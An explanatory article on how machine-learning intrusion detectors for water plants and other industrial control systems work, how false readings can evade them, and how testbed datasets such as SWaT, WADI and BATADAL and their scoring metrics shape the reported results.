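# Machine-learning intrusion detection in critical infrastructure: how it is evaded and how testbeds measure it

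## What does a machine-learning intrusion detector watch in an industrial plant?

A machine-learning intrusion detector for an industrial plant learns from recorded data, usually from normal operation, and raises an alarm when the plant's current sensor readings or network traffic look wrong. Water utilities, grid operators and factories have a particular reason to want one, because an intruder in a plant can open a valve or stop a pump as well as steal or delete data. The intruder can also send false readings to the control room at the same time, as the Stuxnet malware did when it sabotaged nuclear centrifuges.

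Detection is possible because a physical process obeys physical laws. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo et al., 2016) gives the example of a water tank. When the plant opens the tank's intake valve, the water level should rise, and if it does not, something is wrong with the controller, the valve or the sensor. To stay hidden, an attacker therefore has to send values that are consistent with each other and with what the plant was doing a minute earlier.

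### From the sensor to the archive

An industrial control system consists of the computers, networks, sensors and actuators that run a physical process. For example, a tank might have a level sensor, an intake valve and an outlet pump. The sensor measures a level of 800 mm and sends that reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and commands actuators. The PLC compares the level with its set points and opens or closes the valve, and then the sensor measures again. Each cycle of such a loop can take from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

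The same reading also goes to a supervisory system (SCADA), which collects data from all the controllers, often by polling them at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples). The system displays the level on the operators' screens and stores it in a data historian, the plant's archive of past readings. In a water network, the controller may be at a remote pumping station and send its data over a telephone line, a radio link or a satellite.

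A detector that uses sensor readings usually sits at the end of this chain. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) describes a layout in which the controllers report sensor values and actuator states to the supervisory system, which passes them to the detector. The detector receives information about the tank only through those reports.

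The effect of a false reading therefore depends on where along the chain an attacker inserts it. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) distinguishes two places. A false tank level inserted between the sensor and the controller misleads the controller too, which may then overfill or drain the tank. If the false level is inserted between the controller and the supervisory system, it deceives only the operators and the detector and doesn't affect the tank, so an attacker would pair it with direct manipulation of the valve or the pump. A plant can also place its monitor on the field network beside the sensors, where readings reach it before a compromised controller can rewrite them. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) allows for monitors both there and at the supervisory level.

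### Why plants monitor messages they cannot authenticate

Readings are much easier to falsify in transit when messages carry no proof of their origin, which is often the case. "Many OT protocols have no authentication at any level," NIST writes. OT, or operational technology, includes industrial control systems. A supervisory system that receives "level 800 mm" over such a protocol cannot check who sent the number or whether someone changed it on the way. According to *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with four other departments and agencies, most OT networks still run without authentication or encryption, on equipment with a working life of decades.

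Secure versions of the common protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but few plants use them. CISA interviewed operators in the water, transport, chemical, energy and food sectors to find out why, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports their answers. Upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component originally did, sometimes plus a licence fee. Certain protection messages must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators feared that slow processors could not sign them in time. They also feared that an expired certificate might cause a device to drop a critical safety message. Segmenting the network and monitoring it continuously seemed more predictable in cost and easier to justify.

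Monitoring also avoids disturbing the equipment. A network tap copies passing traffic without adding any, whereas NIST warns that an active scan can make old devices unstable. CISA therefore lists increased monitoring among its measures for plants that cannot promptly patch a vulnerable system.

It is still second best. A digital signature lets the receiver reject an altered message outright, while a detector can only judge whether the content is plausible. (Signatures have a gap of their own, since a controller under the attacker's control would presumably sign false readings as readily as true ones.)

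### Traffic or process

A network-based detector monitors which devices communicate, what kinds of messages they send, and the timing of those messages. Industrial traffic suits this approach because machines exchange the same messages over and over. Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, measured packet timing in a simulated plant. On one wired link, a packet arrived every 46.06 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37 milliseconds. Over a wireless channel with heavy interference, the average was almost the same, at 45.97 milliseconds, but the standard deviation rose to 1.47 milliseconds. A detector that had learned the wired timing could not distinguish that interference from an attack, which is a problem because plants are adopting wireless links.

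The larger weakness of monitoring network traffic is that the traffic can look normal while carrying false values. Urbina and colleagues point out in their survey that an attacker who controls a sensor or a controller can keep to the usual addresses and message formats and change only the values. A process-based detector examines those values, meaning the sensor readings and actuator states, but it cannot detect an intruder who is still exploring the network and has not yet affected the process or its readings.

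Lenz and colleagues argue that a plant needs both kinds of coverage, preferably in a single model. Separate detectors each need their own training data and tuning, and nobody has settled how to combine their alerts.

Erba and Tippenhauer identify several regularities in process data that a detector may check. One is spatial consistency, which means that readings agree with one another at a given moment because several sensors measure parts of the same process. They illustrate this with an attacker who replays old camera footage of a public square on a loop. Anyone who can see the weather from another window will notice the mismatch. Another is temporal consistency, which means that each reading follows from the one before, since a tank does not fill instantly. Each sensor also has its own statistical properties, such as its average and the size of its measurement noise.

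Few detectors check everything, and an attacker is free to falsify whatever a detector leaves unchecked. PASAD, which Aoudi and colleagues published in 2018, learns how each sensor's signal evolves but never compares one sensor with another.

### Learning from attacks or from normal operation

A classifier in the strict sense learns a boundary between normal and attack behaviour from labelled examples of each. It can be very good at recognising attacks that resemble its examples. But plants record few attacks, and Erba and colleagues note that it is hard to stage them without damaging the plant. A classifier trained on a few known attacks also may not detect a new one.

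Most industrial detectors learn only what normal operation looks like and flag any large enough departure from it as suspicious. Research datasets typically support this approach with one recording of normal operation for training and a second that mixes normal operation with attacks for testing. Abnormal behavior is not always malicious, so a detector may flag a worn pump or a rare maintenance routine as readily as an intrusion. CISA warns that the learning period has to capture all of a plant's operating modes.

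### Predicting the next value

The oldest common design predicts each reading and compares the prediction with the actual reading. Suppose the tank level is 800 mm, the valve is open and the pump is off. The model has learned from past data that the level then rises by 5 mm per time step, so it predicts 805 mm, but the sensor reads 801 mm. The residual, which is the reading minus the prediction, is −4 mm. The detector raises an alarm if residuals grow too large.

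In its simplest form the model is a weighted sum of the last few readings of the same sensor:

ŷ(k+1) = α₀ + Σ αᵢ yᵢ

where ŷ(k+1) is the predicted next reading, the yᵢ are recent readings and the weights αᵢ are those that make the squared residuals on past data as small as possible. This is an autoregressive model, and it knows nothing of valves and pumps. A state-space model adds the commands:

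x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k),  y(k) = C x(k)

Here x is the state of the process, which may include quantities that no sensor measures, u holds the commands to the actuators, and y holds the sensor readings. The matrices A, B and C come from physical equations or from recorded data. Urbina and colleagues found that models of this second kind did better against stealthy attackers. This makes sense because a level that rises smoothly while the valve is closed can appear normal if the model doesn't include the valve. A neural network can replace either formula, and the detector still compares the prediction with the actual reading.

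Simple mathematics can be enough to model a real process. For the acidity control in a water treatment testbed, Urbina and colleagues used a model that adds a fixed change to the last pH value. The change is −0.1 per step, starting 35 steps after the acid pump switches on, and +0.1 per step, starting 20 steps after it switches off.

### Reproducing the current readings

A reconstruction-based detector takes in current and recent readings and reproduces the current ones. It commonly uses an autoencoder, a neural network whose output has the same form as its input. The middle layers are usually narrower than the ends, so the network cannot simply copy the readings and has to use the relations among them, such as the relation between flow through a pipe and a running pump. Because it is trained only on normal data, it reproduces normal readings well and unusual combinations badly.

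Erba and colleagues set out the procedure for the detector they studied. For n readings, the detector subtracts each reproduced value from the actual one to get the differences d₁ to dₙ, and averages their squares:

ε = (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n

The detector compares this mean squared error, ε, with a threshold that its designers set at the 99.5th percentile of the errors on the training data. One normal time step in 200 therefore exceeds the threshold, which would come to 432 seconds a day in a plant that records every second. To reduce these false alarms, the detector averages ε over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if the average is too high. The window was 60 seconds for a real testbed with a reading every second, and 45 minutes for a simulated water network with a reading every 15 minutes.

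Averaging the error across sensors gives an attacker some room to falsify a reading without being detected. Suppose a plant has 82 readings, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the network reproduces all of them perfectly except one, which is off by 0.5, or half its range. Then ε is only 0.25/82, or about 0.003. Whether this raises an alarm depends on how noisy the training data were. In practice, a false reading often makes the network reproduce related readings less accurately too, which raises ε.

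### Learning which states occur together

The third design produces rules that an engineer can read. It first turns the data into statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the valve is open", "the pump is off", "the level is above 900 mm" and "the level is rising". An algorithm then counts which statements occur together in the recording of normal operation. It keeps combinations that occur often and have few or no exceptions, such as "whenever the valve is open and the pump is off, the level is rising". The detector then checks every rule at each step while the plant runs and raises an alarm when one is violated. Feng and colleagues published a detector of this type in 2019, and Erba and Tippenhauer classify it as data mining.

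CISA describes a related approach, specification-based detection, in which people who know the process define its valid behaviour by hand. Learned rules save that work and may include relations that no engineer thought to write down, but they may also include coincidences that held during the recording and no longer hold a month later.

Much depends on the first step, which is dividing continuous readings, such as temperatures and fill levels, into states. Lenz and colleagues compared several ways of doing this for process mining, a related technique that also needs discrete labels, and found that the best choice changed with the score they used to judge it. They also tried a large language model as the detector, hoping to avoid choosing such settings. They used data from SWaT, a small water treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. Monitoring the whole process needed more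 than the 96 gigabytes of graphics memory on their machine. When they monitored its parts separately, the model raised alerts almost constantly for all but one of them.

### Adding up small deviations

A detector that produces residuals needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. The simplest rule is to raise one whenever a single residual exceeds a limit. Urbina and colleagues call such tests stateless because they use only the current residual, and found that the vast majority of earlier work relied on them. An attacker can evade a stateless test indefinitely by keeping each residual below the limit.

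The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) keeps a running total instead:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + |r_t| − d)

The total S_t starts at zero. At each step t, the test adds the size of the residual r_t and subtracts a fixed allowance d, never letting the total fall below zero. When S_t exceeds a limit, the test raises an alarm and resets the total to zero. The allowance has to be larger than the average residual in normal operation, or the total would tend to rise even when nothing was wrong.

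In the tank example, d is 2 mm and the limit is 10 mm. Each 4 mm residual adds 2 mm to the total, and each 2 mm residual adds nothing.

| Step | Total with residuals of 4 mm | Total with residuals of 2 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 mm | 0 mm |
| 2 | 4 mm | 0 mm |
| 3 | 6 mm | 0 mm |
| 4 | 8 mm | 0 mm |
| 5 | 10 mm | 0 mm |
| 6 | 12 mm: alarm | 0 mm |

The total reaches the 10 mm limit at the fifth step and exceeds it at the sixth, which triggers the alarm. Residuals of 3 mm would trigger it at the eleventh step. A stateless test with the same limit would never detect any of these residuals.

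Urbina and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on their testbed, setting both to a false-alarm probability of 0.01. When they made the acid pump ignore its "off" commands while reporting that it was off, only the cumulative sum detected the attack. In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) calculated how far an attacker could push a system without triggering a cumulative sum, and how far without triggering a chi-squared test, which judges one measurement at a time. They also found an advantage in keeping the history.

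The right-hand column of the table shows what an attacker can still do. If the model predicts each level from the last reported level, a false signal that drifts by 2 mm per step never changes the total, yet after a hundred steps it is 200 mm from the true level. A smaller allowance would limit the attacker to a slower drift but cause more false alarms. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025), a study of attacks on water networks, handles this trade-off in the usual way, using historical data to adjust the allowance and the limit until the test gives the desired false-alarm rate. Urbina and colleagues concluded more generally that detectors should be compared by how much damage an undetected attacker can still do at a given false-alarm rate.

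### The vocabulary of attacks and scores

An evasion attack falsifies the input of a trained detector so that it misses an attack on the process. In Erba and colleagues' formal definition, the detector labels the true readings x "under attack", and the attacker looks for a change δ that makes it label x + δ "safe". The simplest version is replay, in which the attacker sends previously recorded readings in place of the current ones. A poisoning attack instead corrupts the data used to train the detector. According to NIST, some products keep updating their model of normal operation. This gives an attacker more time to attempt poisoning.

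A white-box attacker knows the detector's internals, including its thresholds, while a black-box attacker does not. The black-box attacker in Erba and colleagues' experiments still knows that the plant uses a reconstruction-based detector, but not its architecture or settings. This attacker also can't test false readings on the real detector, because a failed attempt might raise the alarm. One alternative is to test them on a surrogate model, the attacker's own imitation of the detector.

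Attackers also differ in what they can reach. A constrained attacker can falsify only some of the plant's readings, perhaps those of a single pumping station. Erba and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can read all the data but alter only part of it from one who can read and alter only that part. When a plant's sites are kilometres apart, the constrained attacker is often the more realistic assumption.

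To see how a detector is scored, suppose a test recording lasts 10,000 seconds, 500 of them under attack. The detector flags 300 of those 500 seconds and 95 of the 9,500 normal ones. Its recall, the share of attack data that it flags, is 300/500, or 0.60. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 300/395, or 0.76. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.67. Its false positive rate, the share of normal data that it flags, is 95/9,500, or 0.01. In a plant that records every second, that rate means more than 14 minutes of false alarms a day.

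Accuracy, the share of all seconds that the detector labels correctly, is 0.97 in this example, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.95. Erba and Tippenhauer prefer recall because test recordings contain far more normal data than attacks. In a comparison of binning methods by Lenz and colleagues, one method had an accuracy of 0.77 and a precision of 0.71, but its recall rounded to 0.00. A detector that alarms all the time has a recall of 1.0, so recall means little without the false positive rate or the precision.

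## What do the water testbeds and their datasets contain?

Researchers evaluate process-based detectors mainly on a few public recordings. The best known comes from SWaT, a water testbed run since March 2015 by iTrust, a cybersecurity research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. A recall or F1 score reported "on SWaT" usually refers to 11 days of data from this one plant, beginning on 22 December 2015.

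### SWaT as a plant

According to iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the plant treats about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages. Raw water flows into a tank in stage 1, and pumps in stage 2 add chemicals that disinfect it and adjust its acidity. Stage 3 forces the water through ultrafiltration membranes, which remove particles larger than 0.1 micrometres. Ultraviolet lamps in stage 4 destroy the remaining chlorine, which would damage the reverse-osmosis membranes of stage 5. Those membranes split the flow into purified water and a reject stream. Stage 6 stores both and uses the reject water to flush the ultrafiltration membranes.

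Each of the six stages has its own controller. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes two networks. One carries readings and commands between the field devices and their controllers, and the other connects the controllers to the supervisory system. Because the stage 1 pump supplies the later stages, a disturbance in the first tank can reach the others.

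For the recording, the team emptied all the tanks, started the plant and ran it without a break. The historian stored 51 values once a second, from 25 sensors and 26 actuators, for a total of 946,722 samples. Some of these columns carry little information. Eight of the actuators are backup pumps, and one is a pump the team had not yet installed. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, found six actuators that stayed constant.

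The first seven days contain no attacks, but for the first five or six hours the tanks were still filling and the plant was not yet in steady operation. On the other four days the team launched 36 attacks. They assumed an intruder who was already inside the network and could alter data on its way to the controllers. Of the 36 attacks, 26 targeted a single sensor or actuator, four targeted several in one stage, and six spanned more than one stage.

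iTrust lists 41 attacks, while Nijsse and colleagues found 35 unbroken runs of attack labels. The lengths of the attacks matter more than their number. According to *DKD-KAN* (2026), 54,621 samples (12.14%) in the attack file are labelled as attacks, which is about 15 hours of data. One of the 35 runs, a disruption of the filtration stage, lasts 10 hours, although Goh and colleagues describe attacks lasting from a few minutes to an hour. A detector that flagged only this run would still have a recall above 0.6.

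### Three attacks on two tanks

On the evening of 29 December, the team tried to make the stage 1 tank overflow. They shut off its outlet pump and held the tank's level reading at 700 mm for 12 minutes. The level normally rises and falls in a regular cycle, but the recording is flat during the attack. The disturbance outlasted the attack, and Goh and colleagues report that the data took nearly two hours to settle.

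*Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) describes another attack in which the team again held the reported level at 700 mm, but this time kept the outlet pump running for 20 minutes to drain the tank rather than overflow it. A detector that used only the level sensor would receive the same constant reading in both attacks, so it would need the state of the pump or the flow through the pipes to distinguish them.

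In the third case, the team let the controller run the pump but raised the level reading of the stage 3 tank to 1,100 mm for seven minutes. The controller responded as if the tank were too full and ran the pump that empties it, while the real level fell below its low mark. The pump normally runs when the tank is full, so the signs of the attack are the sudden rise in the reading or a level that stays high while water flows out. Goh and colleagues note that a longer attack could have emptied the tank and damaged the pumps.

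### WADI, the distribution network

iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* describes WADI, a physical testbed that opened in July 2016 and takes water from the public supply or from SWaT. The water passes through two raw-water tanks and two elevated reservoirs to six consumer tanks. The testbed can imitate leaks, malicious chemical injections and water hammer (a pressure surge in a pipe).

Its main recording covers 123 variables over 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks. The attackers wanted to cut off the consumer tanks. According to Kravchik and Shabtai, they opened valves, falsified readings and partly concealed what they did. In December 2019, iTrust removed periods in which the plant had been unstable and corrected the dates in the table of attacks, so scores from before and after these changes may not be comparable.

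### C-Town, simulated and then emulated

BATADAL was a 2017 competition for which seven teams built attack detectors. *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes the simulated town water network it used, C-Town, which was based on a real one and has 429 pipes, seven storage tanks, 11 pumps and nine controllers. A hydraulic simulator calculated the flows, and the teams received hourly values for 43 variables. One file covers a year without attacks, a second contains seven attacks for development, and a third contains seven more for the test.

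These attackers do try to hide their actions. In one attack, the attacker sends the controller of two pumps a false level of 0.5 m for tank T1, which is low enough to switch both pumps on. The pumps run for 60 hours, until the tank reaches its full 6.5 m and overflows. To hide the rise, the attacker adds a changing offset to the level that the supervisory system receives. Other attacks replay data recorded at the same hour one or two days earlier.

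The simulation also has weaknesses. Kravchik and Shabtai found that after an attack that overfills tank T2, the water network returned to its usual cycle immediately, whereas a real tank would need time to drain the excess water. They also found that the data showed the valve as open, although the competition's organisers had reported that the attack hid the valve's status by replaying earlier readings.

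BATADAL contains no network traffic. *High-Fidelity Cyber and Physical Simulation of Water Distribution Systems. I* (Murillo, Taormina and colleagues, 2023) presents DHALSIM, an emulator that produces such traffic by connecting the same kind of hydraulic simulation to virtual controllers. The controllers exchange real industrial messages over an emulated network, where packets can arrive late or not at all. If a water-level reading is lost, the pump may switch at the wrong moment, which changes the actual water level. Purely simulated data lack such effects, and Murillo and colleagues consider these data unrealistically "clean" for designing detectors.

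DHALSIM also lets researchers see what an attacker has hidden. The *C-Town dataset generated with DHALSIM* (2022) stores the true state of the water network next to the values that the supervisory system received, along with the captured packets. A physical testbed's historian stores only the values it receives. In *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems* (2024), Erba, Murillo and colleagues used an extended DHALSIM to record 51 weeks of normal operation, each with its own starting levels, demand and network conditions. They added eight physical disruptions and 25 attempts to conceal them.

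| Recording | Process | Variables | Normal operation | Attacks | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, 2015 | physical | 51 | 7 days | 36, mostly unconcealed | yes |
| WADI, 2017 | physical | 123 | 14 days | 15, partly concealed | no |
| BATADAL | simulated | 43 | 365 days | 14, many concealed | no |
| C-Town with DHALSIM, 2024 | simulated, with emulated network | 39 | 51 weeks | 8 disruptions, 25 concealed versions | yes |

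### Other industries and later recordings

Before SWaT, researchers relied on power, gas and water datasets from Mississippi State University. Goh and colleagues describe the power data as simulated and the gas and water data as coming from very small laboratory setups. The datasets' creators acknowledged that the data also contained unintended patterns that let a learning algorithm easily separate attacks from normal operation. In 2015 they revised the gas data to make them more random.

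HAI is now the usual alternative to the water datasets. It combines a boiler, a turbine and a water treatment process with simulated power generation, and *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) reports 50 attack scenarios in the version it uses. HAI is useful for checking methods developed for tanks and pumps. Nijsse and colleagues automatically searched each dataset for physical rules, such as that a running pump moves water. They found several in each water dataset but only three weak ones in HAI, where actuators hardly ever switch during the training record.

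iTrust has kept adding to SWaT, but mostly with normal data. Its releases include 136 hours without attacks from 2017, one hour with six attacks from July 2019, and a set of malware infections from December 2019. The latest on its list dates from December 2023, when SWaT and WADI ran for 105 hours, almost all of them with SWaT feeding WADI, and nobody attacked either. More attacks are available from iTrust's *Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown (CISS)*, an exercise in which outside participants attacked the running plant in 2017 and 2019. iTrust also operates testbeds for electric power and for ships. Even so, *DKD-KAN* still describes the 2015 release as the most commonly studied in March 2026.

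*AquaSense-ICS* (October 2026) combines real water-quality measurements with simulation, because SWaT and WADI have few instruments that analyse the water itself. An attack on dosing, rather than on levels and flows, would show up mainly in water-quality measurements.

### What a physical testbed adds

A utility can record years of normal operation, but it can't let researchers attack the water supply. Goh and colleagues point out that if the utility's archive contains an anomaly, the operator can only assume that a fault or an attack caused it. On a testbed, the people who label the data also carried out the attacks, so they don't have to assume the cause.

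The equipment is also real and can break. This makes the consequences of an attack credible, but it gives experimenters a reason to stop early, as with the stage 3 pump, whereas a simulated tank can overflow for 60 hours without damaging anything.

Real instruments also age. Kravchik and Shabtai measured how far each variable's distribution shifted between the training and test files. For each variable they took F₁(x), the share of training values at or below x, and F₂(x), the same share for the test values, and calculated the area between the two curves:

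K-S* = ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx

If a sensor behaves similarly in both periods, the area is close to zero. The area was very small for all but one of BATADAL's variables, but many of SWaT's variables differed greatly between the periods. A detector that works on BATADAL's simulated network may therefore fail on a plant because the plant has changed since training, even with no attack.

### Flaws in the recordings

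This drift is realistic, but it makes SWaT awkward to use as a benchmark. Nijsse and colleagues found that readings from the water-chemistry instruments shifted by up to 18 standard deviations between the normal and attack recordings, as reagents ran out and probes became dirty. With those channels included, their detector had an F1 score of 0.27 and precision of 0.16. The F1 score rose to 0.756 when they removed the channels, but they also fixed a scaling fault affecting six constant actuators at the same time, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from each change.

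WADI has similar problems. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) reports that one channel stayed at zero throughout the 14 days of normal operation and that another was recalibrated between the two files. Kravchik and Shabtai removed 12 unstable variables from the dataset.

Removing such channels is common and understandable, but the detector can then no longer detect an attack that appears only in them. Choosing the channels by comparing the training file with the test file, as Kravchik and Shabtai recommend where both are available, also uses information about the future that a plant operator wouldn't have. For other cases, they suggest comparing two halves of the training data and checking again during operation, which a plant could do.

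The labels are only approximate. Goh and colleagues set them by hand from the logged start and end times of each attack. Some attacks had no immediate effect, so the first samples labelled "attack" may look entirely normal. A bigger problem is that the labels return to "normal" before the plant does. After the 12-minute attack on the first tank, the plant was disturbed for well over an hour while the labels said "normal". A detector that correctly kept its alarm on during that time would be charged with false positives. Some ten-minute attacks were only ten minutes apart, so the plant may not have recovered from one before the next began. WaterFutures' *BATADAL (BATtle of the Attack Detection ALgorithms)* also describes some of the labels in BATADAL's development file as approximate.

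For the study of evasion, the most serious gap in SWaT is that the attackers rarely hid what they did. Kravchik and Shabtai note that when an attack changed the plant's state through an actuator, the attackers usually left the change visible. High recall on these data shows that a detector can catch an intruder who makes little effort to hide. Erba and Tippenhauer call for datasets with more complete attacks. Meanwhile, most researchers who study evasion alter the readings in existing recordings.

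A week of normal operation also leaves out many conditions. The first version of the SWaT recording began with half an hour in which the storage tank was draining. iTrust later published a version without that half hour because it considered draining part of maintenance. The cut is reasonable for a benchmark, but it removes an operating mode that a detector in a running plant would have to learn. The recording also covers no change of season, and it comes from a plant not much larger than a laboratory.

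### Attacks beyond two labels

All these datasets label each moment as normal or under attack. *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) examines the attack data in more detail, partly because operators need to respond differently to different disturbances. A pressure spike may call for an immediate shutdown, whereas a slowly drifting sensor can wait for recalibration.

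They cut SWaT, WADI and HAI into overlapping windows of 60 samples and calculated five quantities for each. Drift is the slope of a straight line through the window, multiplied by a measure of how well the line fits. Spike is the largest change from one sample to the next. Oscillation is the share of steps at which the signal changes direction. Repetition is the signal's highest correlation with a copy of itself shifted by 5 to 30 samples. Switching is the number of times an actuator changes state. They then took the 95th percentile across the plant's variables for each quantity. The table gives the medians for normal windows and attack windows. It omits switching, which had a median of zero throughout.

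| | SWaT normal | SWaT attack | WADI normal | WADI attack | HAI normal | HAI attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.059 |
| Spike | 0.216 | 0.032 | 0.116 | 0.140 | 1.732 | 2.150 |
| Oscillation | 0.363 | 0.454 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.644 | 0.631 |
| Repetition | 0.906 | 0.795 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.945 | 0.948 |

In HAI, the plant's readings fluctuate more during attacks. In WADI, attacks barely change how much the readings fluctuate. In SWaT, the readings fluctuate less during attacks and make much smaller jumps, which Kampourakis and colleagues interpret as a sign of frozen readings. A detector that looks for sudden changes might therefore do well on HAI and badly on SWaT.

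The calm in SWaT may have a simpler explanation. The 10-hour filtration disruption supplies well over half of the attack data, and a plant may be less active while its filtration is disrupted. The 95th percentile also leaves out the one or two variables that react most strongly, and most SWaT attacks targeted only one sensor or actuator, so the figures describe the whole plant's behavior more than the attacker's effect on a particular reading.

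Kampourakis and colleagues next labelled each attack window with its dominant behaviour and trained a random forest, a standard classifier, to recognise it. They scored it with macro F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores. On SWaT, the score was 85.44% for separating attack from normal and 37.84% for identifying the behaviour. It fell from 85.21% to 42.92% on WADI, and from 76.67% to 58.01% on HAI.

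Kampourakis and colleagues note that the drop doesn't mean the classifier misses attacks. Naming a behaviour is harder than detecting an attack, and the labels come from the researchers' own formulas. Two of them checked 60 windows by eye and agreed with the formulas 98.3% of the time, but they had also designed the method. The uneven mix of labels probably lowers the score too. The paper reports an entropy of about 0.33 for SWaT, where an even spread over all the labels would give 1.79, so about nine in ten attack windows must share one label. The classifier therefore has few examples of the other behaviours to learn from, yet each behaviour counts equally in the average score.

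## How accurate are the detectors when nobody tries to evade them?

Studies of evasion usually report how far a detector's score falls once the attacker starts to falsify readings. A fall in recall from 0.9 to 0.1 means little if the 0.9 came from a generous scoring rule or from a test whose answers had leaked into the training data. Both problems have been common in this field.

Scores vary a good deal even on the same testbed. Kampourakis and colleagues' random forest had a macro F1 of about 0.85 on both SWaT and WADI, but that average includes the score for normal operation, which is much easier to recognise. If the normal windows in SWaT scored about 0.98, the attack windows scored only about 0.73. Nijsse and colleagues' detector reached an ordinary F1 of 0.756 on SWaT after they removed the drifting instruments. *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Deep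 Learning Approaches* compares several neural networks. The best on SWaT, a type of autoencoder, had an F1 of only 0.509, though others scored almost 1.0 on some datasets of network traffic.

Nobody can rank these detectors by their scores, because the studies use different metrics, keep different sensors and use different training data. Some older scores on SWaT are much higher than any of these, mainly because of how researchers counted.

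### Credit for a whole attack

Point adjustment, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, was for years the default way to score detectors on time series. If the detector flags any second of an attack, the scorer marks every second of that attack as detected before calculating precision, recall and F1. This makes some sense, because an operator who receives one alarm can start to investigate and doesn't need another every second.

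The trouble is that a random alarm earns the same credit. Suppose a detector ignores the plant altogether and raises an alarm in any given second with probability p = 0.005. The probability that it flags at least one second of an attack lasting L seconds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^L

For an attack of 600 seconds, P is 1 − 0.995^600, or about 0.95. The detector flags three of the 600 seconds on average, a true recall of 0.5%, but 95% of the time the scorer counts all 600 as detected. P rises with the length of the attack, from 26% for one minute to practically 100% for one hour.

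Precision rises as well, because the credited seconds count as correct alarms. SWaT's attack file covers about 450,000 seconds, of which 54,621 are labelled as attacks. The random detector would flag about 1,980 of the roughly 395,000 normal seconds. If it were credited with every attack, its precision would be 54,621/(54,621 + 1,980), or 0.965, and its F1 score would be 0.98. In practice it would miss a few short attacks and score slightly lower. Without the adjustment, its F1 score would be about 0.01.

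*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2021) reports results for random anomaly scores. With point adjustment, the F1 score was 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI, as good as or better than the best published detectors. Without it, the F1 scores fell to 0.216 and 0.109. A detector that flagged every second of SWaT's attack file would also have an F1 score of 0.216, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.121.

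They also found that untrained neural networks did about as well as published detectors, even without point adjustment. This finding is less well known than their first and perhaps more worrying. A plausible explanation is that an untrained network's output hardly depends on its input, so its error is large whenever the readings are far from their usual values, which makes it a crude range check.

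Point adjustment is particularly unsuitable for studying evasion because it counts a 600-second attack as fully detected even if the attacker conceals 599 of those seconds. The operator does get an alarm, but whether anyone would act on a one-second alarm depends on how many such alarms arrive on an ordinary day.

### What researchers use instead

Several replacements for point adjustment still credit the detector with a whole attack, but set a stricter condition for doing so. Kim and colleagues proposed PA%K, which applies the adjustment only if the detector flags at least K% of the attack. With K at 20, the random detector would have to flag 120 of the 600 seconds, which will practically never happen. Another variant requires an alarm within the first k seconds. With a limit of 60 seconds, the random detector's chance of being credited with any long attack falls from near certainty to 26%.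 Sørbø and Ruocco (2023), in *Navigating the Metric Maze*, point out that precision can still be unreasonably high under this rule. They suggest calculating precision before adjustment whenever point adjustment is used.

*TimeSeriesBench* (2024) recommends counting events instead of seconds, so that SWaT's 10-hour attack counts no more than a ten-minute one. Under this scoring, the random detector may still hit nearly all of the 35 attack periods, but each of its roughly 1,980 isolated false alarms counts as a separate event, so its precision drops below 0.02.

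Time-aware precision and recall combine two measures, as *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) explains. One depends on whether an alarm covers more than a set share of the attack, and the other gives credit for how much of the attack it covers. The choice of metric can change the result considerably. When Lenz and colleagues compared ways of dividing sensor values into bins, one method had an ordinary F1 score that rounded to 0.00 but a time-aware F1 of 0.23.

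Other measures avoid choosing an alarm threshold. A ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, a precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under either curve summarises the detector in one number. Paparrizos, Boniol and colleagues (2022), in *Volume Under the Surface*, extended both areas to attacks that last for a while. Their measure, VUS, gives partial credit for alarms in a buffer around each attack and averages over buffers of different widths. A wider buffer also catches more random alarms, however. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) therefore borrows a correction from the study of clustering:

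Adj(V) = (V − E[V_rand]) / (V_max − E[V_rand])

Here V is the detector's score, E[V_rand] is the expected score of a random detector, and V_max is the score of a perfect one. If random detectors average 0.6 and the maximum is 1, a detector that scores 0.8 has an adjusted score of 0.5.

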